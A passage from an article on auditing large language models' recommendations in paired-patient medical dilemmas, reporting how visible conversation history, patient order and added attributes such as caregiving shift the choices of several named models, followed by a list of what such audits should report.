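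They compared the two versions for eight attributes in each model, using the smaller of the two clinical gaps. In 16 of the 32 comparisons, the effect of the added sentence differed significantly depending on whether the model's earlier answer was visible. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. In 11 of the 16, the recommendation moved further towards Person B when the earlier answer was visible. For example, the sentence about caregiving raised GPT-5-mini's rate of recommending Person B by 81 percentage points when its earlier answer was visible, but by only 2.5 points in new conversations. DeepSeek V4 Flash's recommendations, by contrast, tended to move less when its earlier answer was visible.

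The article suggests that when someone repeats a question and adds a fact, the model treats the fact as one that is supposed to matter. Consistent with this, recommendations didn't shift when the researchers repeated the question unchanged or added only whether a case number was odd or even, and more loaded wording, such as "disadvantaged background", often increased the shift. But this explanation doesn't account for DeepSeek's results.

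Person B was always second and always had the lower chance of success, so the researchers also gave the favoured description to Person A. GPT-5-mini then moved towards Person A in all 32 conditions, which rules out a simple preference for the second person. The evidence is weaker for the other three models, which did so in 13 to 23 of the 32.

In the main experiment, the larger of the two clinical gaps generally produced smaller shifts and fewer changes of recommendation. For GPT-5-mini, caregiving and low income still changed some recommendations at the larger gap, while most other attributes quickly lost their influence. In further tests with success rates of 85% and 60%, the researchers found no meaningful shift, though they don't give the figures. The labels in this experiment therefore seem to have mattered less than a 25-percentage-point difference in treatment success. In small tests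 of the conditions most likely to produce a shift, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed none.

Conversation history also affected the share of random decisions in the kidney study. Hosseini and colleagues originally kept all the vignettes and questions in one conversation, as in the human study. When they asked each question separately, that share fell from 83% to 64%. Random choice remained the most common answer, as they point out, but the share of definite choices roughly doubled.

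Starting a new conversation for each dilemma avoids these effects. But if a hospital's system would keep earlier cases in the conversation, the audit should also test the model that way, with the dilemmas in random order.

### What an audit should report

To let others judge these artefacts, an audit should report:

- how often the first-listed patient won, and how often the winner changed when the order was reversed, compared with repeats in the same order
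- whether the model could call a tie or ask for a random draw, the exact wording of that option, how often the model used it and how the analysis counted it
- how many dilemmas the model answered, refused or answered unclearly, broken down by the groups of the two patients and by answer format
- whether each dilemma began a new conversation and, if not, what the model could see of its earlier answers
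- the group effect at each survival gap, including pairs with equal chances
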